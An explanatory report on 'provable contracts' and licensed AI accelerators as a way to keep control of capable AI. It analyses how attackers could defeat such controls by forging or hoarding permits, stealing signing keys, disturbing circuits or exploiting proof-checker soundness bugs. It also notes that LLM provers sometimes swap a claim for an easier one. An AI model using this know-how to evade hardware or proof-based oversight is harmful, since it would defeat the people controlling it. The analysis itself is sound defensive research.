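# Provable hardware and provable contracts: how far formal guarantees about physical systems hold against capable AI attackers

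## The proposal and the form of its guarantee

A provable contract is secure hardware that allows a physical action only after checking that the action complies with a formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro introduced the term in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) as part of a plan for keeping control of machines more intelligent than people. Under their plan, a DNA synthesiser would not operate, a drone would not fly and a data-centre chip would not run an AI program until the device had checked a proof that doing so was safe.

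The plan builds on formal verification, which uses machine-checked logic to prove that a model of a system meets its specification. The model is a mathematical description, such as the text of a program with rules for what each instruction does. Engineers have used these methods on chip designs and critical software for decades. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend them to locks, motors and laboratory machines, with guarantees that hold even against an attacker cleverer than anyone who designed the defences. The proof covers only the model, so how far it protects the device from an attacker depends mostly on what ties the model to the device.

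### The 2023 proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro expect every artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, to hack systems and break codes as well as the best human hackers. They regard the usual tuning of models towards human preferences as valuable but inadequate, partly because anyone can alter an openly released model. They therefore propose building safeguards into the machines that an AI would need in order to do harm. One of their examples is a terrorist group that wants to release an engineered virus. The design software, the chips that run it, the factory that makes those chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only after checking a proof of safety, so the group would be blocked at every stage.

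The plan uses four terms. *Proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. The receiving machine checks the proof, so it need not rely on the good faith of the program's author. A *provable contract* may check such a proof or a cryptographic signature before it lets a device act; Tegmark and Omohundro present it as a generalisation of blockchain smart contracts. A *provable meta-contract* governs how people create or change other provable contracts, for example by setting the voting procedure for amendments. *Provably compliant hardware* is a physical device that provably meets a formal specification, such as a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key.

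The definition of compliant hardware just given comes from a table in the paper. In the running text, Tegmark and Omohundro define it more weakly, as hardware whose operation a provable contract governs. A drone would meet this weaker definition as soon as somebody fitted a contract module into its controls, but that would imply nothing about the module itself. Since a provable contract is itself "secure hardware", its security must also be established. The guarantee therefore needs the stronger definition, which requires a proof about the physical device.

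The proposal has three steps. First, developers use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge. Second, they use AI to rewrite these discoveries as proof-carrying code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that this code will generally not consist of neural networks, since the insides of a language model look too messy to verify. Third, industry adopts a global standard for compliant hardware and operating systems that run only code with a proof of compliance, under specifications as strict as the risk requires. AI may write the code and the proofs, but people write the specifications with AI assistance and keep control of the proof checker. This division of labour is reasonable because a proof can be easy to check even when it is hard to find. For example, a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. The most urgent applications are nuclear weapons and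 biohazard laboratories, followed by AI chips, their factories and their supply chains.

Tegmark and Omohundro's central claim is that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Courts deter breaches of contract with sanctions, but they hold that violating a provable contract would be "provably physically impossible". Compliant hardware, they argue, could no more run forbidden code than our universe could run a perpetual motion machine. They also argue that no other path leads to controllable AGI. The central claim is sound as mathematics. If a theorem states that no input makes a certain program open a certain gate, no amount of intelligence will find such an input. But calling a breach physically impossible also assumes that the gate in the device behaves like the gate in the theorem, which the theorem does not establish.

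### What the authors concede is missing

Tegmark and Omohundro admit that some components of the plan do not yet exist, and they end with a list of challenge problems, several of which concern applying a theorem to a physical device.

They ask for a formalism for provably compliant hardware, to match the one that already exists for software. They start from the idea that any physical system can be approximated as a classical or quantum computation. Someone then has to bound the error of that approximation and translate that bound into practical limits on what the lock or the motor will do. Without an error bound, we can't tell how much a proof about the computation constrains the motor.

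They also ask for formal models of tamper detection, which they call critical because the security of the whole system rests on the hardware that checks the proofs. They imagine a device with sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure, plus a precise rule for when to warn the rest of the network and when to carry out zeroisation, the erasure of secret keys as soon as the device detects tampering. They want a design that is safe against specified levels of attack, but a few lines later they would like proofs of detection for every physically possible attack. The first goal needs a finite list of attacks, while the second would require a complete account of what physics permits an attacker to do to a chip, and nobody has a formal version of that. They grant in the same passage that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device,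 and that a device which wipes or disables itself gives attackers a way to deny service.

Sensors are a separate problem because tamper detection depends on them. An attacker might hack a single camera and alter its video stream, so Tegmark and Omohundro suggest cross-checking several sensors and ask for a formal way to quantify the reliability of the result. Their stated goal for sensors is extremely high confidence, which is sensible but weaker than a guarantee that an attack is impossible.

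Tegmark and Omohundro make two further requests, about chip manufacture and networks of contracts. Researchers have shown that a malicious chip maker can hide a capacitor that charges whenever a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a back door. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips designed so that inspectors can detect such flaws with provably high confidence. For networks of contracts, they look to John von Neumann's work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts. That theory needs extending because it assumes that parts fail at random, whereas an attacker chooses which parts fail. Without progress on these problems, the proposal offers only proof-carrying code on hardware that its users must trust.

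### One permit, from issuer to computation

Tegmark and Omohundro describe an application they call "throttled AI", in which an AI chip needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep operating. If the tokens expire quickly, whoever issues them can shut the chip down by withholding new ones. They credit the idea to Anthony Aguirre, whose 2022 post *Crypto-fed Computation* describes chips that lose most or all of their capability when the keys stop coming. Aguirre required that defeating the lock take changes so substantial that they amount to remanufacturing the chip. He added that designing such systems was not his area of expertise.

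Other writers have since worked on the same mechanism under the name "offline licensing". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licences as temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a pause button that governments could press after the chips have left the factory. In this report, a licensed accelerator is an AI chip that computes only while it holds a fresh, validly signed permit.

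Permits of this kind rely on two cryptographic tools. The first, a hash function, turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can compute the hash of a file, but nobody should be able to find a file that produces a given hash, or two files that produce the same one. Aguirre's simplest scheme uses only a hash function. The maker stores a text and a list of hashes in the chip, and each key is a random number that, combined with the text, produces one of the listed hashes. The chip erases each entry after use, so the total amount of computation it can ever perform is fixed at the factory.

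A digital signature is more flexible. The issuer publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key, which it uses to compute a signature on a message, usually on its hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact message. The chip needs only the public key, so it holds no signing secret for an attacker to extract.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version for existing chips. The permit is a small file with a device number, a permit number, an allowance of clock cycles and the regulator's signature. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, a little over a week at 1.5 gigahertz. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, accepts the file only if the device number matches, the permit number exceeds every number used before, the allowance is reasonable and the signature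 is good. The later design by Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the check into circuitry. It also replaces the record of old permits with a nonce, a number for one-time use that the chip generates afresh for each request. A permit then passes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A circuit on the chip generates a random nonce, and the owner forwards it to the issuer. | Nonces do not repeat, and nobody can steer them. |
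| Decision | The issuer decides whether this owner may go on computing. | The issuer knows which chip will use the permit and applies the intended rule. |
| Signature | The issuer signs a permit for that nonce and sends it back. | Nobody else can use the private key. |
| Check | The chip compares the nonce and verifies the signature with the public key in its wiring. | Nobody can forge a signature, the circuit computes the check correctly, and no outside disturbance flips the answer. |
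| Credit | The chip raises its usage allowance. | The allowance starts at zero, and only a valid permit raises it. |
| Computation | The allowance falls by one with each authorised operation. | The meter counts every operation, and no useful computation can avoid the controlled circuits. |
| Halt | At zero, the chip blocks the logic that the allowance controls. | The finished chip matches the design, and nobody has rewired it since. |

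The rule holds even if the network between chip and issuer is untrusted. A permit altered in transit fails the check, and an attacker who cuts the connection can only stop the chip.

The decision step is difficult because the chip in Petrie's main circuit design stores no secret with which to sign its own request. The issuer therefore cannot tell which chip a bare nonce came from. An approved owner could forward nonces from smuggled chips, and the issuer could then defend itself only by rationing permits per owner. Aguirre had asked for requests that nobody could spoof to obtain keys for a third party. Meeting that demand would put a secret back on the chip, where an attacker might extract it.

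Hoarding is a separate problem. Aguirre noted that a chip could request more keys than it needs and save up credit, and Petrie's firmware design has a similar weakness because owners may store unused permits. If the issuer stops signing, a chip with a year's supply keeps computing for a year. This defeats the purpose of the switch, even though the chip meets its specification because all the signatures and counts are correct.

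The conditions in the table mean little without a threat model, which lists what an attacker can see, touch, compute and spend. In his circuit design, Petrie mainly considers a covert private project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock chips at scale, which he defines as 10,000 or more. He also considers a more ambitious case, a state that has the chips in its laboratories, may have helped make them and may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography. Unlocking a single chip after months of laboratory work would not defeat this design, but it would defeat a contract whose violation is supposed to be physically impossible.

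### If the assumptions hold

Any guarantee that rests on formal verification has the form

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ⇒ M ⊨ S

which reads: if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ all hold, then model M satisfies specification S. For the licensed accelerator, S could state that the chip computes only while its allowance is above zero, and that the allowance rises only after the issuer has signed the current nonce. M would be a mathematical description of the nonce generator, the checking circuit, the counter and the logic they control. The assumptions come from the right-hand column of the table. Even the neatest part of the argument needs one. A circuit can establish that a signature passes the check, whereas S requires that the issuer made it, and the step from one to the other assumes that nobody can forge signatures.

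M is a model of the chip, so a proof about M applies to a physical device D only under the further premise that M can do whatever D can do under any attack in the threat model. The behaviours of D are then a subset of the behaviours of M, and since S holds for everything M can do, it also holds for D. A more generous model, which allows misbehaviour the device is not capable of, makes this premise more likely to hold but the proof harder. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) build the same idea into their definition, which requires a world model that covers all relevant future effects and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much. They also allow the conclusion to be a bound on a probability where an outright proof is not feasible. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors, so within a year they had themselves co-written a definition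 in which the guarantee holds relative to a model.

No proof can establish the premise about D. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, explain that deduction gives certainty about what follows from axioms, but only observation can show how well a model fits the world. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, illustrate this with row-hammer, an attack that flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Models of memory had assumed that a cell changes only when a program writes to it, and row-hammer makes that assumption false. Every theorem about those models remains true, since an implication with a false premise is still valid, but it guarantees nothing about a machine on which the attack works.

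The obvious attack is therefore to leave the proof alone and make one Aᵢ false, since the defender needs all of them to hold. Gerwin Klein, explaining the proofs about the operating-system kernel seL4 to a general audience in 2009, wrote that the assumptions are where an attacker would have to look. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that the start-up code is correct. It advises readers who worry about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead. They belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not itself establish. A good proof makes the trusted base smaller and easier to inspect, which is very valuable even though it cannot eliminate the trusted base entirely.

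Murray and van Oorschot classify the assumptions by who can do something about them, and this classification fits the licensed accelerator well. The manufacturer controls whether the right public key is in the wiring. The assumption that an attacker cannot edit thousands of circuits on one chip without ruining it is an expectation about the attacker. Murray and van Oorschot warn that such expectations create a moral hazard, since one can always make a proof succeed by assuming a weaker opponent. The assumption that the random-number circuit produces random numbers is a hypothesis about hardware, which someone has to test.

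Precise figures also depend on assumptions. Petrie puts the chance that a fresh 128-bit nonce matches one from 36 trillion earlier permits at about 10⁻²⁵. (His own factors multiply to 3.65 trillion, which would make the chance even smaller.) This figure assumes a sound random number generator, and Petrie himself calls the integrity of such generators difficult to verify. In general, if pᵢ is the probability that assumption Aᵢ fails, the probability that the guarantee lapses lies between the largest pᵢ and the sum of them all, so the guarantee is no more reliable than its least reliable assumption.

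Cost is a better measure than probability against an intelligent attacker, because the attacker chooses which Aᵢ to attack. If making Aᵢ false costs cᵢ, then breaking the guarantee costs no more than the smallest cᵢ. Petrie's circuit design greatly raises some of these costs. It scatters thousands of independent security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of an Nvidia H100. An attacker who uses a laser to disturb the checks has to succeed against most of them without damaging the surrounding logic. But this redundancy protects only against failures that the attacker must cause separately. A thief who copies the issuer's private key can open all the blocks that accept it at once, and so can a mathematician who breaks the signature scheme they share. Petrie therefore proposes splitting the key among several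 parties and mixing blocks with different cryptography, including some that use no cryptography.

The links between a written rule and a fact in the world follow from the same form. S may fail to capture what people wanted, as with the hoarded permits, and the program that checks the proof may be wrong. After that, each link depends on the one below it. A proof about the licensing software shows that H ⇒ S, where H means that the processor does what its manual describes. If engineers then verify the circuit, they show that R ⇒ H, where R means that the transistors behave like the logic in the design. Together these give R ⇒ S, so R replaces H in the trusted base, along with any assumptions specific to the circuit proof.

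R depends on how the factory made the chip and on what anyone has done to it since. No circuit proof covers the other assumptions, which are that forging a signature is infeasible, that the issuer's rules and the procedure for changing them are sound, and that meters, clocks and tamper sensors report accurately. With more proofs, engineers can reduce some of these to lower-level assumptions. The seL4 project, which has taken this further than most, expects that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people will have to validate them by other means.

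## Specifications, proofs and proof checkers

The 2023 plan can leave proofs to an untrusted AI because they are much easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A checker compares each step with the rules, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof. Finding a proof requires a search among all possible lists, and their number grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will shrink the search by splitting a goal into parts. If proofs are strings of bits, a 100-bit proof has 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, while two subgoals with 50-bit proofs have only 2⁵⁰ + 2⁵⁰ in total.

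### Proof-carrying code, step by step

Necula and Lee described proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), two years before the thesis that Tegmark and Omohundro cite. They wanted an operating system to run its users' small programs inside its own protected memory, where a single bad write could corrupt the whole machine.

The operating system, or host, first publishes a safety policy, which is the specification that every program has to meet. The policy has three parts: a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula called its verification condition, a set of axioms for proving such formulas, and a precondition that the host guarantees whenever it starts the program. Necula and Lee derived the procedure from an abstract machine, a simplified description of the DEC Alpha processor with safety checks that the real processor lacks. The abstract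 machine checks a condition rd(a) before each read from address a and wr(a) before each write to a, and it halts if a check fails. The proof must show that no check can fail, and the real processor can then safely run the program without the checks.

In their example, the host keeps a table in which each user has a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A user's program may read both, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The host puts the address of the user's entry in register r0. Leaving out a technical condition on the size of r0, the precondition is

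rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8))

Suppose that a user submits four instructions: load the tag into r1, jump to the end if r1 is zero, store a number at r0 + 8, and return. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction. The return requires nothing. The store requires wr(r0 + 8). The jump makes that requirement conditional on r1 ≠ 0. The load adds rd(r0) and replaces r1 with the tag, which gives

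rd(r0) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8))

The precondition already contains both halves, so the proof takes only a few lines. If the user had left out the jump, the verification condition would have been rd(r0) ∧ wr(r0 + 8). The tag might be zero, so this condition does not follow from the precondition, and the user could not have proved it.

The host recomputes the verification condition from the code it receives and checks that the proof establishes that formula. In a later version of the system, described by Colby, Lee and Necula (2000), the producer has the compiler and the proof generator, while the host has a proof checker and its own copy of the procedure that computes the condition, so the host does not need to trust the producer's tools. An attacker who alters the code usually changes the formula, and the altered program is accepted only if it still obeys the policy. Necula and Lee tried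 the method on packet filters, small programs that select network messages. The host checked each proof once, in one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made with the other safe methods they compared.

Necula and Lee's filters contained no loops. A loop needs an invariant, a property that holds on every pass, and somebody has to supply it. They also left the processor's cache, timing and interrupts out of the abstract machine, partly because a complete description would be hard to trust. A program could therefore satisfy their policy and still leak secrets through a side channel. The policy can also be faulty. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* discusses two further obligations. The policy's rules must be consistent with each other, and the host must meet the conditions that the proof assumes. If the rules contradict each other, every program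 has a proof. If the host puts the wrong address in r0, the user's proof is still valid but no longer protects the table.

A licensed accelerator could use the same method for its firmware. For all code outside the licensing routine, its policy would make wr(a) false at the address where the usage allowance is stored. The proof would then show that no other code can raise the allowance, but someone would still have to specify what the licensing routine should do.

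### A specification for the licensed accelerator

Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. The rule for the licensed accelerator is almost the same sentence. A first attempt, about the signal that switches the computing circuits on, might be:

1. Whenever the chip is enabled, it has received a permit with a valid signature.

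This allows replay. An owner can keep an old permit and present it again forever, and the signature remains valid. The repair is to require freshness:

2. Whenever the chip is enabled, it has received a validly signed permit for its current nonce.

But a chip could draw one nonce when the owner first switches it on and never draw another, and a single permit would then last for the life of the chip. So the specification also needs a clause about renewal:

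3. The chip draws a new nonce at least every T clock cycles and never draws the same one twice.

This clause also prevents hoarding, since a permit for one period is not valid in the next. A random number generator cannot satisfy the clause with certainty because it may repeat a number, so the designer has to use a counter that keeps its value when power is lost or allow a small probability of repetition.

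A chip that never switches on its computing circuits satisfies all three clauses. They are safety properties, which forbid bad events, and a device that does nothing causes no bad events. To exclude it, the specification has to require some service:

4. If a validly signed permit for the current nonce arrives at least k cycles before the period ends, the chip is enabled within k cycles.

The fourth clause conflicts with zeroisation, because a chip that has detected tampering should stay off whatever permit it receives. Adding an exception for tampering removes the conflict, but a chip whose tamper alarm is always on would then satisfy the clause without ever running.

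| Faulty chip | Clause 1 | Clauses 1–2 | Clauses 1–3 | Clauses 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any signed permit, however old | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Keeps one nonce for life | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Never computes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Computes on circuits that the enable signal does not control | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The last chip is the most worrying because it satisfies every version of the specification. All four clauses are about the enable signal, and none requires useful computation to stop when the signal is off, so even a perfect proof of all four would not reveal the omission.

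### Specification errors in practice

Similar errors occurred in SP1 Hypercube, Succinct's commercial product for producing cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor. In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used the proof assistant Lean to verify 62 processor instructions against the official RISC-V specification. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counted complete and correct proofs for 51 of them.

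Three of the remaining instructions had no theorem. For an instruction that compares a register with a constant, a copying error had left a theorem with two contradictory assumptions, that a certain value was 0 and that it was 1. Such a theorem is vacuous, since it is true of any circuit. The circuit happened to be correct, but if an engineer had broken it later, the theorem could still have been proved. Four instructions that load two or four bytes had theorems that described loading one byte, so even a finished proof would have established the wrong behavior.

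For the jump instruction JALR, RISC-V requires the processor to clear the lowest bit of the target address before jumping, but SP1 did not do so. The theorem about JALR assumed that the address was divisible by four before any clearing, which excluded the inputs that would have exposed the fault. On those inputs, SP1 crashed rather than certifying a false result. The project aimed to prove only that the executions SP1 accepts are correct, so refusing a valid execution violated no theorem, just as a chip that never computes violates none of the first three clauses.

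An ordinary test suite exposed the JALR fault by comparing SP1 with a reference implementation. Alex Hicks then gave an AI agent that case as an example and told it to list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether each was reasonable. The agent found the vacuous theorem and the wrong load widths, which Gunton thinks a manual review of the assumptions would have missed. Succinct fixed the JALR fault in its next release.

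Other checks are more systematic. An engineer can rule out contradictory assumptions by exhibiting one concrete state that satisfies all of them. To test whether a specification is strong enough, the engineer can mutate the design, for example by deleting the comparison of nonces, and try the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require freshness. If it fails, the reason may be trivial, so it is better to prove that the mutated design violates the specification by giving a run in which it does. *Mutating Lean proofs looking for issues* applies mutation to proofs written by language models. Mutation finds only the omissions that somebody thought to try, so it would miss the last chip in the table until an engineer thought of that design.

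AI provers make these checks more important. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warns that a model may replace a claim with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. Rute (2025) mentions proofs that look convincing because of inconsistent variables placed before the theorem, which is much like the mistake in SP1. He considered such cases rare so far. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, expects AI to draft specifications but holds that people must still read the formal statement and confirm that it matches what they meant. People can do this for four clauses about a permit, but it is much less clear that anyone could read, or even write, a specification of "harm".

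### What the checker needs

If the specification is right, the guarantee still depends on the program that accepts or rejects the proof. Proof assistants contain a lot of code for proof search and readable notation, and their designers try to confine the trusted part to a small kernel. ITP School (2023) describes two ways to do this. In the de Bruijn approach, the system writes out a complete proof that a simple, separate checker can examine. In the LCF approach, named after a system from the 1970s, all reasoning passes through the kernel. *50 years of proof assistants* explains that the programming language enforces this by letting only the kernel create objects of the type "theorem", and only by applying inference rules to axioms and existing theorems. A provable contract has to accept proofs from strangers as files, so the de Bruijn approach suits it better.

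A small kernel doesn't help if the logic is unsound or somebody adds a false axiom, since anything follows from a contradiction. The SP1 proofs declared four axioms. Two state that a certain memory check always succeeds. This is reasonable for that design, but the engineers assumed it without proof because Lean could not work through a loop in the official specification within its limits. Rute's rule of thumb is that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. According to Gunton, a bug in the software that translates readable Lean into the kernel's language could not produce a proof of a falsehood, but it might cause the kernel to check a valid proof of the wrong statement.

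The checker also depends on its compiler, supporting libraries and processor being correct. *Who Watches the Watchers* reports on an attempt to break a compression program that was written in Lean and had proofs about its behaviour. A malformed 156-byte ZIP file made Lean's runtime, the support code beneath every compiled Lean program, write past the end of a block of memory. The proofs relied on the runtime being correct. Some verification tools have no small kernel and rely instead on the answers of large automatic solvers. *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check that the security company TBTL found in one of these solvers, cvc5. The bug could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

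### AI and the soundness bugs of 2026

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list thread begun by Schmalz that he had never seen a soundness bug in a prover spoil a piece of work. He had often seen work ruined because the model did not match reality, an axiom was wrong or the theorem was irrelevant. The SP1 audit fits his experience. But honest users rarely stumble on kernel bugs, whereas attackers search for them, and AI has made that search much easier.

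In the summer of 2026, researchers found several ways to make Lean accept false theorems, at least three of them with AI help. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July credit Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of False, from which every other statement follows. Exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already get false proofs accepted by simpler means. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may have been written to deceive.

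Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers' account as quoted by skybrian, traces the error to the way the kernel handled data types nested inside one another. An intermediate step dropped some unused parameters, so the kernel never checked them, and Kumar's proof contained an invalid expression there. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour after his report. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for that day, comparator did not protect against the bug this time.

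According to Lean's notes (2026), the August release fixed three more soundness bugs, one of which could also get past comparator. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as correct because of a flaw in a text-slicing function outside the kernel. The firm had found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

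The usual defence is to run several kernels written by different people. The Lean project lists four, in three programming languages, and argues that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch. The Lean Kernel Arena tests such checkers on proofs they should accept and proofs they should reject. In Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda*, an experimental checker accepted 100 of 102 valid cases and rejected all 49 invalid ones. This is good evidence that the checker resists known tricks, but only weak evidence that it would resist new ones.

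Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda did not share the official kernel's bug, but the old version had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept the expression the official kernel failed to inspect. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug, whose fix was a week old. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had ported that part of the code.

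Adding a second kernel does not multiply the failure probabilities when an attacker chooses the proof. If two kernels each failed independently at random on one proof in a million, both would fail on the same proof about once in 10¹². But an attacker can write a proof that targets a bug in each kernel, and the effort required is only the sum of the effort to find each bug. A second kernel is still well worth having, since Kumar's proof had to exploit two distinct flaws because of it.

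People disagree about how much worse this will get. Anyone who reviewed Kumar's file could see the cheat, but *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records its author's bet that within a year a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. A colleague has taken the other side. Kumar had a commercial interest in the subject, as his company uses Candle, a checker that is itself formally verified. Paulson did not gloat over Lean's trouble in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, noting that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that, for all he knew, another would turn up the next day.

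A soundness bug in a proof checker built into an accelerator would be much harder to fix than one in Lean. If the checker is part of the chip's wiring, the bug stays until the owner replaces the chip. If the maker can update the checker, anyone who steals the key for signing updates can install one that accepts every proof, valid or not.

### Does the completeness theorem leave only one path?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that any approach without proofs will fail. They start from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Even the largest computer has finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find and a malicious one will exploit.

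This is correct for a fixed finite model, and proving it does not require Gödel's completeness theorem. A machine with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ states, so one could list every state it can reach from the start and check each against the specification. If none violates it, the list is a proof, and if one does, the path to that state is an attack. The restriction to finite machines matters because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a program with unlimited memory can be safe on every real run and still have no proof of safety from the chosen axioms.

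The argument puts no practical limit on the length of the proof. A circuit with only 1,000 bits of memory can have about 10³⁰¹ states, too many for anyone to list. Well-structured designs often have much shorter proofs, but the completeness theorem does not guarantee one. An engineer who fails to find a proof cannot conclude that an attack exists. If one does exist, it may be just as hard for the attacker to find. The argument also applies only to the model, so a device that departs from it, as memory does under row-hammer, can fail even when a proof exists.

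Cryptography raises a more basic difficulty, which is that for every nonce, some string of bits passes the signature check, because the issuer could compute it. An attacker could guess that string or the private key. The claim that no input enables the chip unless the issuer has signed is therefore false in an exact model of the chip, so it has no proof. An engineer cannot fix this by adding an axiom that every valid signature came from the issuer, because the axiom would contradict the model's definition of the signature check. By the completeness argument, every licensed accelerator that relies on signatures is unsafe. Such an accelerator may still be secure in the ordinary sense, because a successful guess is expected to take far more computation than any attacker could perform.

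Cryptographers handle this by proving a different kind of statement: any method that forges signatures with more than a certain probability, within a certain number of steps, would also solve a mathematical problem that they believe to be hard. Tegmark and Omohundro hold up this work as an example for hardware, and it gives them their best reply. They can give up the word "impossible" and ask for proven bounds. Among their challenge problems is a method for proving that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below specified limits. For the accelerator, the target would be

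P(the chip is enabled without a signature from the issuer) ≤ ε

for every attacker who stays within a stated budget.

Tegmark and Omohundro also give an argument that does not depend on completeness. Infrastructure might be safe even if nobody has a proof, but people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, both of which a clever adversary can manipulate. Anyone can check a proof without trusting the system that produced it. This is a strong reason to demand a proof from an untrusted AI wherever one is feasible. But a proof is not sufficient, because the value of ε depends on an unproved belief about a hard problem and the match between model and chip depends on measurements, so people still have to rely on the kind of evidence that Tegmark and Omohundro had hoped to avoid.

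## What has been proved about software

A proof about a licensed accelerator's firmware would have the form H ⇒ S, meaning that if the processor does what its manual describes (H), the firmware follows the permit rules (S). Engineers have finished proofs of this form for an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and, in 2026, the encryption library of a messaging app. Testers and hired attackers have spent years looking for faults in some of these programs, so there is now a record of where the guarantees held and where they failed.

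### The seL4 kernel and the helicopter trial

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and devices for every other program. A microkernel such as seL4 keeps only the functions that need this full control, which leaves less code to verify. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues finished a proof about seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C. They had written an abstract description of what each call to the kernel should do, and they proved with the proof assistant Isabelle that

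behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours that the description allows

Verification engineers call this property functional correctness. It rules out crashes and writes through bad pointers because the description allows neither. Later security proofs showed that a program without the right permission cannot read or alter another program's memory. For some processors, the team also proved that the compiled machine code behaves like the C, so the guarantees there no longer depend on assuming the compiler is correct.

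The project's list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, is still substantial. The hardware must be untampered with, and the start-up code, the kernel's handwritten assembly, and the instructions that keep the processor's caches and address tables consistent must all be correct. Devices that can write to memory without going through the kernel must also behave correctly. The proofs don't cover timing leaks.

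*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort for seL4 at about two person-years to build the kernel and twenty person-years to verify it. Several people shared that work and finished it within a few years, so Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* has the unit wrong when it says seL4 "purportedly took twenty years to prove". Verification took ten times as much effort as construction, which helps explain why so few projects followed the example.

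DARPA, the US military's research agency, later tested seL4 against attackers. Engineers rebuilt the onboard software of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, so that seL4 kept the flight-critical programs apart from less trusted ones. In 2015, a red team (hackers hired to attack a system) had six weeks and began with access to one part of the onboard computer. The hackers never reached the flight-critical programs from there (Hartnett 2016, *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed*).

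This is useful evidence because the separation of programs is the property the seL4 proofs establish, and the red team was also free to attack the proofs' assumptions. But it was one human team working through software for six weeks, while the owner of an accelerator has physical access to the chip and can take years. A kernel like seL4 could stop users' programs on the accelerator from accessing the stored allowance, much as a proof-carrying code policy would.

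### The CompCert compiler

Compilers translate the code that people write into machine instructions, and a fault in the translation can undo any proof about the source. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, in the proof assistant Rocq, that its translation preserves meaning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, state the theorem for a source program p and an assembly program a. In simplified form, for programs p that cannot go wrong, it is:

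compile(p) = OK(a) ⇒ every observable behaviour of a is a behaviour of p

"Going wrong" means doing something the C language gives no meaning to, such as reading past the end of an array. Once a program does that, the theorem allows the compiled code to do anything, so CompCert does not make a faulty program safe. The theorem also applies only when compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

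CompCert's proof covers the translation from a tree-like representation of the C program to a similar representation of the assembly. It does not cover the parser that builds the first tree, the code that prints the assembly, or the assembler and linker that produce the final file. The register allocator, which assigns variables to the processor's few storage slots, is within the proof's scope but is not proved directly. Because it is complicated, a verified checker inspects its output on every run instead. This design uses the same asymmetry as the 2023 plan, since an allocation is easier to check than to find.

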